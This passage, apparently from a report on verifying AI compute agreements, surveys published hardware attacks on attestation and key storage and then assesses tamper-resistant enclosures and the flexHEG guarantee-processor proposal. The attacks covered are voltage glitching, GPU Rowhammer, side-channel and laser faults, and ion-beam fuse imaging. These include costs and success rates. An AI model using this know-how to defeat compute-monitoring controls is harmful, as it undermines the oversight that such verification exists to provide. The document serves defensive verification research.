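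Somebody who opens the case can change the processor's voltage, because the processor sends its voltage requests to a regulator on the motherboard that cannot verify their source. Chen and colleagues built a device for about $30 that sent its own requests, and used it to recover secret keys from programs running in enclaves on fully patched machines. They also found that an undervolted processor sometimes used an old value just after a program had changed it. In one test, a program that correctly limited how much data it copied wrote past the limit anyway, so careful programming doesn't rule out this kind of error.

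Intel replied that opening the case was outside SGX's threat model and that it would take no further action. Chen and colleagues tested processors for personal computers, not the Xeons that run TDX, and did not extract an attestation key. They lost one motherboard to an accidental short circuit. They point out that a malicious cloud provider could order motherboards with the attack hardware built in, and a host state with its own server manufacturers could do the same.

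#### AMD's attestation keys

The attack on AMD in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) went further. It targeted the Platform Security Processor, which signs SEV-SNP's attestation reports. The processor's read-only code loads a public key from a memory chip on the motherboard, checks that the key is AMD's, and uses it to verify all later firmware. The researchers lowered the voltage during that check. When the fault succeeded, the processor accepted their key and ran any firmware they had signed with it.

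This gave them the attestation keys for every firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released. AMD derives these keys with a hash chain like the one described earlier, in which each version's secret yields the secrets for all lower versions. The read-only code takes the version number from the firmware it is about to start. The researchers labeled their firmware as version 255, the highest possible, so the code gave it the secrets at the top of the chain. Requiring a minimum version does not protect a verifier against this attack, because the host state can compute the key for any version.

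The equipment cost about $42. Only one or two attempts in a thousand succeeded, but the equipment made about 1,100 attempts an hour unattended. After the researchers tuned it to a particular processor, the average time to a successful attempt ranged from 13.5 minutes for a first-generation EPYC to 46.5 minutes for a third-generation one. Tuning took less than four hours for the third-generation chip. The processor still works afterwards, so the host state can put it back into service.

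Buhren, Jacob and colleagues concluded that attestation was broken on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, all the generations that supported SEV at the time. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement. It cannot rewrite read-only code in chips it has already sold. The researchers did not test the newer Zen 4 and Zen 5, so a verifier would have to ask AMD what it changed. On the older generations, the attack removes AMD's advantage over Intel in TEE.fail, where AMD's signing key was safe because it never left the chip.

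A host state could also use the fault to run modified security firmware on a server without stealing keys. Attestation would still succeed, because the launch measurement covers the confidential VM but not the security processor's firmware. But the state would have to leave the fault-injection device in the server and repeat the fault at every start.

#### NVIDIA's Tegra chips

The closest published precedents on NVIDIA hardware are attacks on Tegra, a family of chips that combine a CPU and a small GPU for cars, robots and game consoles. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes an attack on the Tegra X2, which Tesla used in its Autopilot computers. The chip contains an NVIDIA factory-test loader that accepts unsigned code. Fuses disable the loader in finished products, and the boot code checks those fuses each time the chip starts. A voltage glitch during this check re-enabled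 the loader.

The researchers' first success took about eight hours, but after that they could open the loader within ten seconds. They read out all of the boot code and the keys that decrypt the next stage of firmware. NVIDIA reproduced the result and said that all newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. For chips already in use, it could only suggest making the circuit board harder to tamper with.

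A later attack shows how fault injection on one chip can lead to an attack that works on every chip of the same model. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* describes how Katze used fault injection to copy the Tegra X2's boot code out of a headset. Reading that code revealed an unpatchable flaw in the USB recovery mode of every Tegra X2. The attacker needed the fault only to obtain the code. If the read-only code of a data-center GPU contained such a flaw, a host state could find it the same way and then exploit it on all 20,000 accelerators without further laboratory work.

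A hobbyist has also extracted NVIDIA root keys. *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC*, by plutooo, describes an attack on the separate security processor in the Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch. Lowering the voltage made the processor's encryption circuit return wrong results, and a program written for another games console calculated the keys from a few thousand of these results. One of the recovered keys is labelled as NVIDIA's code-signing key for that processor. The source is the hobbyist's own account, which includes hashes of the keys.

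### Memory faults on GPUs

Software can cause faults too. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in cells arranged in rows. Repeatedly opening one row drains charge from the neighbouring rows, and bits there can flip before the chip refreshes them. This is called Rowhammer. Researchers had studied it on ordinary server memory for a decade before anyone showed it on an NVIDIA card.

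*GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first bit flips induced in GPU memory, on an A6000 workstation card with GDDR6. Flipping one bit in one weight cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.02 percent. NVIDIA advised owners to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data so that it can repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two. If three are wrong, the circuit may process them as a different single error, flip a correct bit and pass on the corrupted data.

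The original attack flipped so few bits that ECC could handle all of them. In *GPUThor* (2026), Lin, Qu and colleagues raised the rate from 16 flips per gigabyte to between 72,000 and 377,000 on four workstation cards. Across the parts of memory they tested, they found 387 double flips and two triple flips. On an A6000 with ECC switched on, they took full control of the host computer after four days of preparation and an attack of under two minutes. NVIDIA issued a security notice in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Earlier that year, two other teams had reached the host's memory from a GPU, but only with the IOMMU disabled (Schneier on Security, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, 2026). The IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device can access, and BIOS settings commonly leave it off.

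All of these cards use GDDR6. Data-center GPUs such as the H100 use stacked HBM instead, and Lin and colleagues saw no flips on the HBM cards they tested. *GPUHammer* had found none on an A100 either. HBM may still be vulnerable, because the error correction inside its memory chips could have hidden single flips, and a different access pattern might work.

Even a working attack on HBM would be of limited use to the host state. The hammering program has to run on the GPU, and in confidential mode only the approved VM can start programs there. Flipping bits in the weights is more likely to damage the declared model than to turn it into a more capable one. The attack also leaves records that an inspector could read. After a double flip, an Ampere GPU permanently retires the affected row, and after nine in one memory bank it marks itself as defective. However, Lin and colleagues found that the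 counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

### Measuring power and electromagnetic emissions

An attacker who wants the key itself can begin with methods that leave the chip working. One is to record the chip's power draw, which was enough to reveal the secret number in the earlier elliptic-curve example. Another is to record its electromagnetic field with a small coil, which can be held over the signing circuit, where other activity interferes less.

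Researchers have used side-channel measurements to extract keys from chips whose main purpose is to keep them secret. In 2021 they extracted the private key from a Google Titan, a small device for logging in to websites. *Side-Channel Analysis on Secure Elements*, by Tangem, a company that sells hardware wallets, puts the equipment cost at about $13,000 and the time needed with the device at several hours. The attacker had to open the plastic casing, which left visible damage, but the Titan still worked.

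Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, attacked security chips made by Infineon, using the YubiKey 5, another login device, as the example. The weakness was in a small step of the ECDSA formula given earlier, s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n. To find k⁻¹, the chip used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which keeps dividing until the remainder is 1. With n = 19, the number of divisions depends on k:

- For k = 10, there are two divisions: 19 = 1 × 10 + 9, then 10 = 1 × 9 + 1.
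- For k = 7, there are three: 19 = 2 × 7 + 5, then 7 = 1 × 5 + 2, then 5 = 2 × 2 + 1.

A real k needs many more divisions, and the electromagnetic recording shows differences in their timing. Roche found that these differences are enough to reconstruct the number being inverted. Infineon had tried to prevent this by first multiplying k by a random mask, so that the recording would reveal only the product. But the mask was only 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion values. A computer can try every mask, calculate the secret key d each one implies, and keep the key that matches the public key.

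Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* reports that the equipment cost €11,000 and that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through 80 highest-level certification evaluations. NinjaLab, Roche's company, listed all of Infineon's security microcontrollers as affected but had not tested the attack on other products that contain them, such as electronic passports. Kondziela (2025) writes in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that Infineon quickly corrected the flaw and that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are safe.

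A treaty verifier should not rely too heavily on a security certificate for the part of a GPU that holds its keys. Infineon's evaluators were looking for this kind of leak and missed it in a chip far simpler than a GPU.

### Light through the back of the chip

Silicon blocks visible light but lets near-infrared light through. Large processors usually sit face down in their package, with the wiring underneath and the back of the silicon towards the cooler. An attacker who removes the cooler and lid can therefore reach the transistors with a laser without cutting any wires. A transistor's voltage slightly changes the light it reflects. In optical probing, the attacker runs the chip, points a laser at one spot and records those changes, which can reveal the bits of a key as they pass. The chip can survive this if the attacker keeps it cool and does not crack it.

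A stronger laser pulse causes a fault instead of being used to read a signal, and it can affect a much smaller area than a voltage dip. In 2024, Kévin Courdesses, an independent researcher, used one to defeat the firmware signature check on the RP2350, a small microcontroller from Raspberry Pi. Courdesses ground away part of the package and fired a pulse at the back of the chip just before it checked the signature. The chip then checked a different, validly signed program but ran the unsigned one. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that Courdesses built the laser system from scratch and that such systems now cost less than €1,000.

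### Imaging the memory cells

The RP2350 was also the target of an attempt to read a secret directly from its memory cells. Raspberry Pi had offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory. Nobody succeeded in the first month, and the company then doubled the prize to $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of 2024. Its *Security through transparency* describes four winning entries and a fifth attack by a team the company had hired.

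The security company IOActive submitted the most invasive entry. The RP2350 stores its secrets in antifuses, tiny insulating gaps that a programming voltage turns into conductors, and designers have generally considered them very hard to read. IOActive exposed the cells and scanned them with a focused ion beam, which charges the surface. The charge drains from conducting cells but not from insulating ones, so the two differ in brightness in the image. Semiconductor companies use the same technique to find faulty connections.

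The image revealed only part of the secret. Two neighbouring cells share a contact, which lights up if either cell holds a 1, so a dark contact means 00 but a bright one could mean 01, 10 or 11. A random 128-bit secret has 64 such pairs. On average, 16 will be dark and the other 48 will have three possible values each, which leaves about 8 × 10²² combinations. For a 256-bit key, the number rises to about 6 × 10⁴⁵, which no computer could search. IOActive expects that an attacker could separate the two cells by cutting connections with the ion beam, though each bit would take some effort.

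Raspberry Pi suggests storing every bit as 01 or 10, so that all the contacts look alike. This encoding would not help against an attacker who cuts the connections, so the company also recommends spreading a key over a larger block of such pairs and hashing the block to recover the key, which forces the attacker to read many more cells correctly.

IOActive believed the method applies to all antifuse memories but had not tried it on other designs or manufacturing processes. Raspberry Pi does not say how many chips the team used up. Taking a chip apart like this normally destroys it. If accelerator 7,412 no longer works, the state cannot use forged reports in its name to hide training on it. The state could put an undeclared accelerator in its place, but it would have destroyed one chip to hide another. Destructive reading is therefore worthwhile mainly when it reveals something that all chips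 of the model share, such as boot code or a common key.

### What carries over to a data-center GPU

None of these attacks recovered the attestation key of a data-center GPU. The methods worked on other chips, and the differences between those chips and a GPU affect each method differently.

| Method | Demonstrated on | Equipment cost | Main difference on a data-center GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage faults | AMD server processors, Tegra X2 | About $42 for AMD | Detectors may be present; size gives little protection |
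| Power and electromagnetic measurement | Google Titan, YubiKey 5 | About $13,000 and €11,000 | Far more electrical noise |
| Laser faults | RP2350 | Under €1,000 | One spot of light covers many more transistors |
| Ion-beam imaging | RP2350 | Not reported | Smaller structures in a package that is harder to open |

Voltage faults are the most worrying for a verifier. A $42 attack worked on AMD's EPYC, a large, modern server processor, despite its complexity and small transistors. The researchers did not have to find a particular transistor, because a voltage dip affects everything on the same supply line. They could control the security processor's power supply from outside the chip. A host state could look for a similar arrangement on a GPU board without opening the GPU's package.

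Whether fault injection would succeed against an NVIDIA GPU depends mostly on the countermeasures NVIDIA says it has built in. Outsiders have little evidence of how well they work.

Power measurements are harder on a GPU that draws hundreds of watts, because the small processor that signs reports uses only a tiny part of that power. The state can leave the rest of the GPU idle while it measures. It can also average many recordings, which reduces random noise by the square root of their number, or a hundredfold for 10,000 recordings. Averaging works only when the chip repeats the same secret calculation. ECDSA uses a new k for every signature, but the H100 derives the same attestation key from its fuses at every full reset until its firmware changes. NVIDIA would need to protect that derivation as carefully as the signing.

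Small feature sizes protect a chip most against optical attacks. Near-infrared light has a wavelength of about 1,000 nanometres, and even special lenses can only focus it to a spot a few hundred nanometres wide. Neighbouring transistors in a leading-edge GPU are only about 50 nanometres apart, so the reflected signal mixes the activity of many of them. An ion beam can resolve finer details, but the attacker first has to open a package that also contains the HBM stacks, and then find the fuses on a die with some 80 billion transistors.

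A well-funded laboratory could still do this work on chips it was willing to destroy. The fuses are in the same place on every chip of a model, so the state would have to find them only once. Fuse cells also tend to be larger than ordinary transistors, because they must carry the current that programs them. But reading them may not be enough. Intel, for example, encrypted its fused keys with another key built into the circuits, and NVIDIA may have done something similar.

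### Countermeasures inside the chip

A glitch detector halts or resets the chip when it detects a sudden dip in the supply voltage. Ordinary voltage sensors are too slow for this. Chen and colleagues note that those already in Intel processors take about a thousand readings a second, and a fault can begin and end between readings. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues describe an NVIDIA patent for circuits on separate supply lines that monitor each other, so that a dip on one line does not disable the circuit meant to detect it. They consider the idea promising but warn that some dips may cause errors without triggering the detectors.

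At their most sensitive setting, the RP2350 chip's glitch detectors caught many voltage faults, but enough got through to make an attack feasible. The detectors missed laser pulses and electromagnetic pulses from a small coil because these were so localised. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, describe five attacks on the chip's secure boot, all of which succeeded despite dedicated countermeasures.

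Encrypting the commands to the voltage regulator would give little protection, because an attacker can replace the regulator. Intel once built regulators into its processors but later stopped. A chip with a built-in regulator would still be vulnerable to electromagnetic and laser faults, and it would still need an external power supply.

Redundant checks force the attacker to cause several faults in a row. If one fault succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, two independent faults should both succeed once in a million. At the AMD attack's rate of 1,100 attempts an hour, the expected wait would rise from about 55 minutes to 38 days. Some smartcard chips also run the same code on two processor cores and stop if the results differ.

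Faults are not always independent, though. The team that Raspberry Pi hired produced double faults on the RP2350 fairly reliably, and Raspberry Pi says it had overestimated how difficult that would be. A redundant check can even introduce a weakness. To detect power failures, the RP2350 read a known value from memory just before and after its security settings. Aedan Cullen, another winner, cut the memory's power right after it had returned the known value. The memory kept returning that value, so the chip used it as its security settings, and those bits happened to switch debugging on.

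Masked cryptography protects against power and electromagnetic measurements. The chip splits each secret into random parts and computes with the parts separately. To hide the four bits 0110, it might pick the random number 1011 and store 1011 and 1101, which give 0110 when combined with XOR. The next time it might use 0010 and 0100. Each part is random, so an attacker who records only one learns nothing about the secret. The attacker has to combine measurements of both parts, and the number of recordings needed rises steeply with the number of parts.

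Raspberry Pi used this method for the encryption that protects the RP2350's firmware and offered another prize for breaking it. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reports that nobody had won after almost six months, so the company made the task easier by removing one of the other defences. An unclaimed prize is weak evidence about what a state could do in several years. But the encryption has so far held up better than the defences in the first challenge, and better than Infineon's 32-bit mask, which was too short.

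A chip can also avoid storing its key by using the physical unclonable functions mentioned earlier. In one type, tiny manufacturing differences bias each memory cell towards 0 or 1 when it receives power. The pattern across thousands of cells is different in every chip but nearly the same each time a given chip starts, and error correction corrects the few bits that vary. The chip computes its key from this pattern at start-up, so an attacker using an ion beam would find no key in the fuses of an unpowered chip. But the key still exists while the chip runs, and an attacker could then target it with faults, probes or measurements.

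AMD applied a simpler protection to only some of the keys in its security processor. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues ran their own code on the processor but could not read the root key that decrypts AMD's firmware, because the encryption circuit would use that key on request without ever outputting it. The secrets from which the attestation keys are derived were in memory that the code could read. If the circuit had protected those secrets in the same way, an attacker could still have made the chip sign false reports, but could not have copied the key to another computer. A host state would then have to repeat the fault on every server, each time it started.

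## Tamper resistance for a data-center GPU

Countermeasures inside a chip slow an attacker down, but the host state can still bring probes, lasers and interposers as close to the silicon as it likes. An enclosure that erases the chip's keys when breached would take away that access. Banks have used small computers in such enclosures since the 1990s, but those computers produce much less heat than a data-center GPU, which can produce a kilowatt.

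### Security modules built for banks

Such a computer is usually called a hardware security module. It stores keys, and banks use it to check PINs and authorise payments. IBM's 4758, a plug-in card from the late 1990s, is the best-known early model.

A conductive mesh, made of fine tracks that wind back and forth, surrounds the module. A sensing circuit inside measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, and a battery keeps the circuit running when the module has no outside power. If somebody drills through the wall:

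1. The drill cuts a track or connects two of them, and the measured value leaves its normal range.
2. The sensing circuit wipes the memory that holds the keys.
3. The module can no longer sign anything or decrypt the data it protected.

Other sensors detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. For example, an attacker could try to freeze the module before cutting into it, because very cold memory keeps its contents for a while after losing power. A temperature sensor can trigger the erasure before the memory gets that cold. Designers also add sensors for radiation, laser light and voltage disturbances.

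An H100 as currently built could not respond to tampering by erasing its device key, because the key is stored in fuses, which hold their contents without power. A GPU that responds this way would need to keep its key in battery-powered memory, or keep the fused key encrypted under another key that it can erase.

FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels of physical protection:

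| Level | Physical protection, in outline |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases keys when somebody opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of a breach from any direction, with erasure, and protection against extreme voltages and temperatures |

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) counted four devices at Level 4, sold by IBM and the company Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, but the makers publish little about how the protection works. One product is an entire server, which HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes as the first cloud-ready server certified to Level 4 of the standard's previous version.

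In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted a key from an IBM 4758, an older security module, without touching its enclosure. A series of permitted commands in IBM's banking software let them export secret keys under a weaker key, which inexpensive hardware could crack. In 2008 another Cambridge team recorded card details and PINs from certified payment terminals by tapping a data line that the tamper sensors did not protect. A GPU in a tamper-resistant enclosure could also be attacked through permitted commands or an unprotected data line.

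Petrie and Aarne think nation-states can probably compromise the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per device difficult to estimate. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the means to defeat, so they would call these enclosures tamper-resistant.

### Heat, cables and repairs

A plug-in security module uses perhaps a few tens of watts, and the heat can escape through a metal case. An H100 uses up to 700 watts. Petrie and Aarne give 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200, and the later B300 uses up to 1,400. In a rack of 72 B200s, the GPUs alone give off 86 kilowatts of heat, and NVIDIA cools the rack by pumping liquid through metal cold plates that sit on the chips.

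The wall of the enclosure could run between the chip and the cold plate, but then all the heat has to pass through it:

temperature difference = power × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area)

An ordinary flexible circuit film 0.1 millimetres thick conducts about 0.2 watts per metre per degree. If it covered the silicon of a B200, which has an area of about 16 square centimetres and gives off 1,200 watts of heat, the temperature difference across the film would be 1,200 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.0016), or 375 °C, far more than the chip could survive. A material that conducts 25 times better would reduce the difference to 15 °C, but it would also have to contain a working mesh.

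The alternative is to enclose the cold plate too. Removing 1,200 watts takes about 1.7 litres of water a minute if the water warms by 10 °C, so pipes have to pass through the enclosure wall, and an attacker could push a probe along one. Petrie and Aarne suggest a porous barrier inside the pipe, or a closed liquid loop that transfers its heat through an exchanger in the wall. For air-cooled machines, they suggest a metal foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure.

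Data cables also have to cross the wall, and anyone outside can read or alter what they carry unless the chips encrypt it. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100 by assuming about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte:

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ operations per second

An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Encrypting NVLink traffic, at 900 gigabytes a second, would take about 3 percent of that compute, and encrypting PCIe traffic would take about 0.5 percent. Encrypting HBM traffic, at 3,000 gigabytes a second, would take 11 percent, which is a good reason to keep the HBM inside the tamper-resistant barrier and leave it unencrypted. In practice, dedicated circuits would handle the encryption, and Blackwell already encrypts NVLink.

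Repairs are harder to plan for. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected stops. Many such faults need only a restart, but a technician can't replace a failed part in an enclosure that must never be opened.

GPU failures matter more as enclosures get larger. If 2 percent of GPUs fail permanently each year, an enclosure with eight GPUs has a 15 percent chance of at least one failure in a year, and one with 72 has a 77 percent chance. A large enclosure could contain spare GPUs and keep working after several failures. Petrie and Aarne consider this easier for NVIDIA's racks, where every GPU connects to central switches, than for Google's TPUs, where each chip passes data to its neighbours.

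The protection also has to last for the chip's whole life, starting at the factory. O'Gara and colleagues suggest powering the sensors during shipment, as is done for refrigerated goods, because an attacker could otherwise work on a chip before it arrives. They assume that accelerators stay in service for about three years. Replacing them that often would force attackers to start again with each generation, if the manufacturer fixes the old flaws. A host state could keep its old chips to preserve a known flaw, so an agreement would need a retirement date for each model.

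### What has to be inside the boundary

The GPU and its HBM share a package, so any enclosure around one protects the other. The enclosure should also contain the voltage regulators and clock circuits, because VoltPillager and the attack on AMD's security processor disturbed the chip's supply voltage from the motherboard. The board's firmware memory and the separate microcontroller that checks it should be inside too. In the forum discussion *Putting the “verifier” on the same chip as the GPU*, one contributor points out that replacing this microcontroller with a counterfeit would be simpler than altering the GPU's own circuits.

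The CPU, which attests to the program that hashes the model weights, is harder to protect because WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop all used the memory modules beside it. A designer could enclose the entire server, including its eight GPUs, two CPUs and all their memory. The declared site would then need 2,500 enclosures, and a failed memory module could put eight accelerators out of use. The enclosure would also have to block unused slots, since Mior used an added card.

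The designer could instead leave the CPU outside the GPU's enclosure and have a processor inside hash the weights as they arrive. The design would then not rely on the CPU, because if the host state used it to send different weights, the hash would be different.

### The flexHEG proposal

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, follows this second approach. David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed the concept. The *flexHEGs memo* (2024) included a FIPS 140-style mesh and a mechanism to disable the chip. Britain's research funding agency ARIA later commissioned a three-part report. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) give the overview in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, and Petrie and Aarne cover the engineering.

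Each accelerator, or group of accelerators, would share a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor. This small, general-purpose processor would check the accelerator's activity against agreed rules and sign a certificate. The certificate might state that a model took less than a stated amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. If somebody broke into the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the secrets on both chips, including the signing key, and could also permanently disable the accelerator.

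In the strongest version, all data and instructions for the accelerator pass through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor can read. The certificate depends on what went into and out of the accelerator, so the accelerator can be a black box, and nobody has to trust NVIDIA's firmware or attestation key.

#### Counting computation across many chips

Training spreads over thousands of accelerators, so the guarantee processors have to combine their counts. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B. B performs another 1,000 and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, but the two chips have performed only 3,000.

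Petrie and Aarne avoid this double counting by keeping a separate entry for each accelerator. B returns the log "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". A compares each entry with its own log and keeps the higher number, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Every message between accelerators includes a log like this, so the final model comes with a count of all the work that could have influenced it.

An enclosure alone would not verify a promise to run only inference, because counting operations would not show whether the site is training a model or only serving one. The guarantee processor would need a detailed log of the computation and a program that can recognise training in it. It could check the log by recomputing random samples, for which Petrie and Aarne suggest about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power. They expect basic checks to take about four person-years to develop, and more sophisticated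 ones at least ten.

#### Design goals and timetable

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals, including that the system should control as well as observe the accelerator, withstand physical attacks, contain no backdoors, and fit existing racks and cooling. As a rough guide, they consider an added cost of 1 to 2 percent acceptable in ordinary use, 5 percent if regulations require it, and 20 percent with high-level political support.

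FlexHEG's proposers wanted it ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. As of December 2026, that date looks unachievable. They estimated that an outside research programme would cost $10 million to $100 million, and that deployment would take two to four years if integration was straightforward. They listed a tamper-evident enclosure as the first project because verification can work without a self-destruct mechanism if inspectors can examine the hardware. They estimated that the enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years.

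Building the guarantee processor into new accelerators would take longer. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier development. If NVIDIA started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between late 2030 and late 2034.

The proposal therefore includes several places for a guarantee processor, some of which would work with existing machines:

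| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network card | On the path between servers, and operators can replace it | Does not carry the NVLink traffic between GPUs |
| Server-management module | Easy to replace; already reads power use | Off the main data path, so an attacker can more easily feed it false readings |
| Added PCIe card | Could read the GPU's memory | NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks such reads |
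| Existing processors on the GPU | Direct access to the chip's state, with no new hardware | Needs NVIDIA's help, and outsiders can't easily audit it |
| New circuit on the GPU die | Hardest to remove or bypass | Takes years and can't protect chips already sold |

Petrie and Aarne favour the network card for a first version. This has a commercial precedent in Amazon's cloud, which uses Amazon's own network cards as a security boundary. But the host state could train a modest model on the eight GPUs of one server at the declared site without sending anything through the card. A verifier would therefore want the guarantee processor to read the GPUs' memory as well, which would require NVIDIA to change its confidential mode.

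### On the GPU die or on a separate chip

If the guarantee processor is a separate chip, an attacker who gets through the enclosure can try to cut it off from the accelerator or feed it false data through the board's wiring. Putting the processor on the GPU die would route those signals through microscopic metal layers, which the attacker would need tools such as a focused ion beam to reach. It would also prevent anyone from diverting finished GPUs before a factory adds the guarantee processor.

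Contributors to the forum discussion disagree about how much protection this gives. One argues that designers could scatter copies of the checking circuit across the die, and considers it infeasible for an attacker to alter many places on thousands of chips without damaging them. Another replies that an ion beam can reach the transistors from the back of the chip, where most chips have no wiring or protection, and that a single alteration may cost less than people assume. Neither had tested their claims on a data-center GPU.

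The checking circuit would also need a counter or clock that the host state can't reset. Otherwise the state could roll the chip back and reuse an old permission. GPU dies may not have suitable rewritable memory for a counter, and a counter on a separate chip would need its own protection.

A separate chip is much easier to audit than a circuit on the GPU die. Its makers could publish the design without revealing NVIDIA's trade secrets, and both states could check randomly chosen chips against that design. They could also install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority's result, so that a backdoor in one would not be enough to change the outcome. With the on-die circuit, both states would have to trust NVIDIA and the factory that makes its chips, and one of the states might have legal power over NVIDIA.

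In *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues built a comparable separate chip, a security controller that attests to accelerators without their own TEE and filters the traffic to them. It occupies 0.46 square millimetres in an older manufacturing process, compared with about 800 for an H100 die. It slowed AI, database and file-system workloads by 1.5 to 5 percent on average, and one controller could handle up to 2,236 accelerators running an image-recognition model. The checking hardware can therefore be small and fast, but the design relies on a secure physical perimeter around the accelerators, because an attacker could otherwise connect them directly and bypass the controller.

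For the 20,000 accelerators already at the declared site, a separate chip in a strong enclosure is the only hardware option. Future GPUs could have the circuit on the die and an enclosure around the package, so that an attacker would have to get past the sensors with enough access to use an ion-beam machine. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest pairing components, so that a GPU stops working if somebody connects it to parts with the wrong identifiers.

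### Enclosures that generate their own key

A battery-powered mesh stops working once the battery fails. A newer kind of enclosure avoids this by using the mesh as a physical unclonable function (PUF), so that the circuit computes an encryption key from the mesh's electrical values. Drilling through the mesh while the power is off changes those values, so the circuit computes the wrong key the next time it starts and can't decrypt the signing key.

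The circuit's error correction determines how much damage it can detect. In a simplified version, the circuit takes five measurements for each bit of the key and uses the majority. The bit stays the same if heat changes one measurement, but if a drill hole changes three, the bit flips and the key is lost. A very thin drill that changed only two would go undetected. Requiring closer agreement among the measurements would catch the thin drill but also produce more false alarms.

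Petrie and Aarne point out other limits. Computing the key can take seconds, but an active sensor responds in milliseconds, so a running chip still needs active sensing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest switching the same circuit to continuous monitoring once it has computed the key. As with PUFs inside chips, the key is exposed to probing while the chip runs, so designers should place the wires that carry it where an attacker would have to destroy the mesh to reach them.

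A physical unclonable function (PUF) is better at protecting a signing key than at disabling a GPU. To disable the chip, designers could encrypt its firmware under the PUF key, but every GPU of the same model uses the same firmware. If an employee of the manufacturer leaked one unencrypted copy, all the chips that had been broken open could become usable again. A verifier who only wants honest reports doesn't have this problem, because each device has a different signing key.

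#### Detecting intrusion by radio

Radio sensing monitors the space inside the enclosure as well as its wall. A transmitter sends out radio waves, and a receiver records how they reflect off the components. Opening the enclosure or inserting a tool changes the reflections. Radio sensing could suit a whole server, where a mesh would have to cover a large surface and leave room for airflow and pipes.

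Petrie and Aarne report that detection tests of the prototype they cite had used only metal probes. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, so those tests are weak evidence that the prototype would detect a plastic or glass tool. Fans and moving coolant could also disturb the signal. O'Gara and colleagues report that nobody has extensively tested existing anti-tamper methods on high-performance AI chips, since most of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. They suggest starting with reprogrammable chips as a substitute if chip designers won't cooperate.

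### False alarms and mass shutdown

Even a low false-alarm rate per enclosure produces frequent alarms at a large site. If a site has 20,000 GPUs, each in its own enclosure, and each enclosure raises a false alarm once in a hundred years, the site would have 200 false alarms a year, or about one every two days. Putting eight GPUs in each enclosure would reduce this to 25 alarms a year, but each alarm would affect eight GPUs, so the site would still lose 200 GPUs a year.

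If the tamper response only erases keys, an inspector could examine each enclosure and install a new key, but if it destroys the chip, the host state needlessly loses 200 accelerators a year. Destructive mechanisms in the literature include blowing fuses across the chip, overloading its circuits and igniting a reactive layer on its surface. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) reports mixed results from physical destruction tests and acknowledges unresolved safety and regulatory problems.

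False alarms also give a cheating state an excuse. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A mismatch could come from an attack, a software error or a cosmic ray, and the alarm doesn't show which. The state can hide tampering among the 200 false alarms if the verifier accepts every alarm as a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every alarm as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms beforehand and agree on steps for investigating the rest.

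A host state would also worry that its rival could shut down every accelerator at once. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper circuit entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But the guarantee processor itself could be set to stop the accelerator unless the owner regularly installs an approved update, for example every three months. Whoever approves the updates could then halt the whole site by withholding approval.

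Requiring several states to approve an update prevents any one of them from imposing new restrictions. But if the chips depend on regular updates and two states must both sign them, either state could stop the other's accelerators by refusing. If three of five states must sign, one state's refusal can't block an update, but three states acting together could still shut down the other two states' accelerators.

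Petrie and Aarne consider a permanent minimum rule under which the chips always keep running at reduced performance. The minimum would have to be low enough to leave the agreement some force and high enough to reassure the owner. Nobody could repair a security flaw in that permanent version without the owner's cooperation. A covert backdoor also remains possible. Petrie and Aarne compare it to Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and warn that a state might cause subtle computing errors instead of an obvious shutdown.

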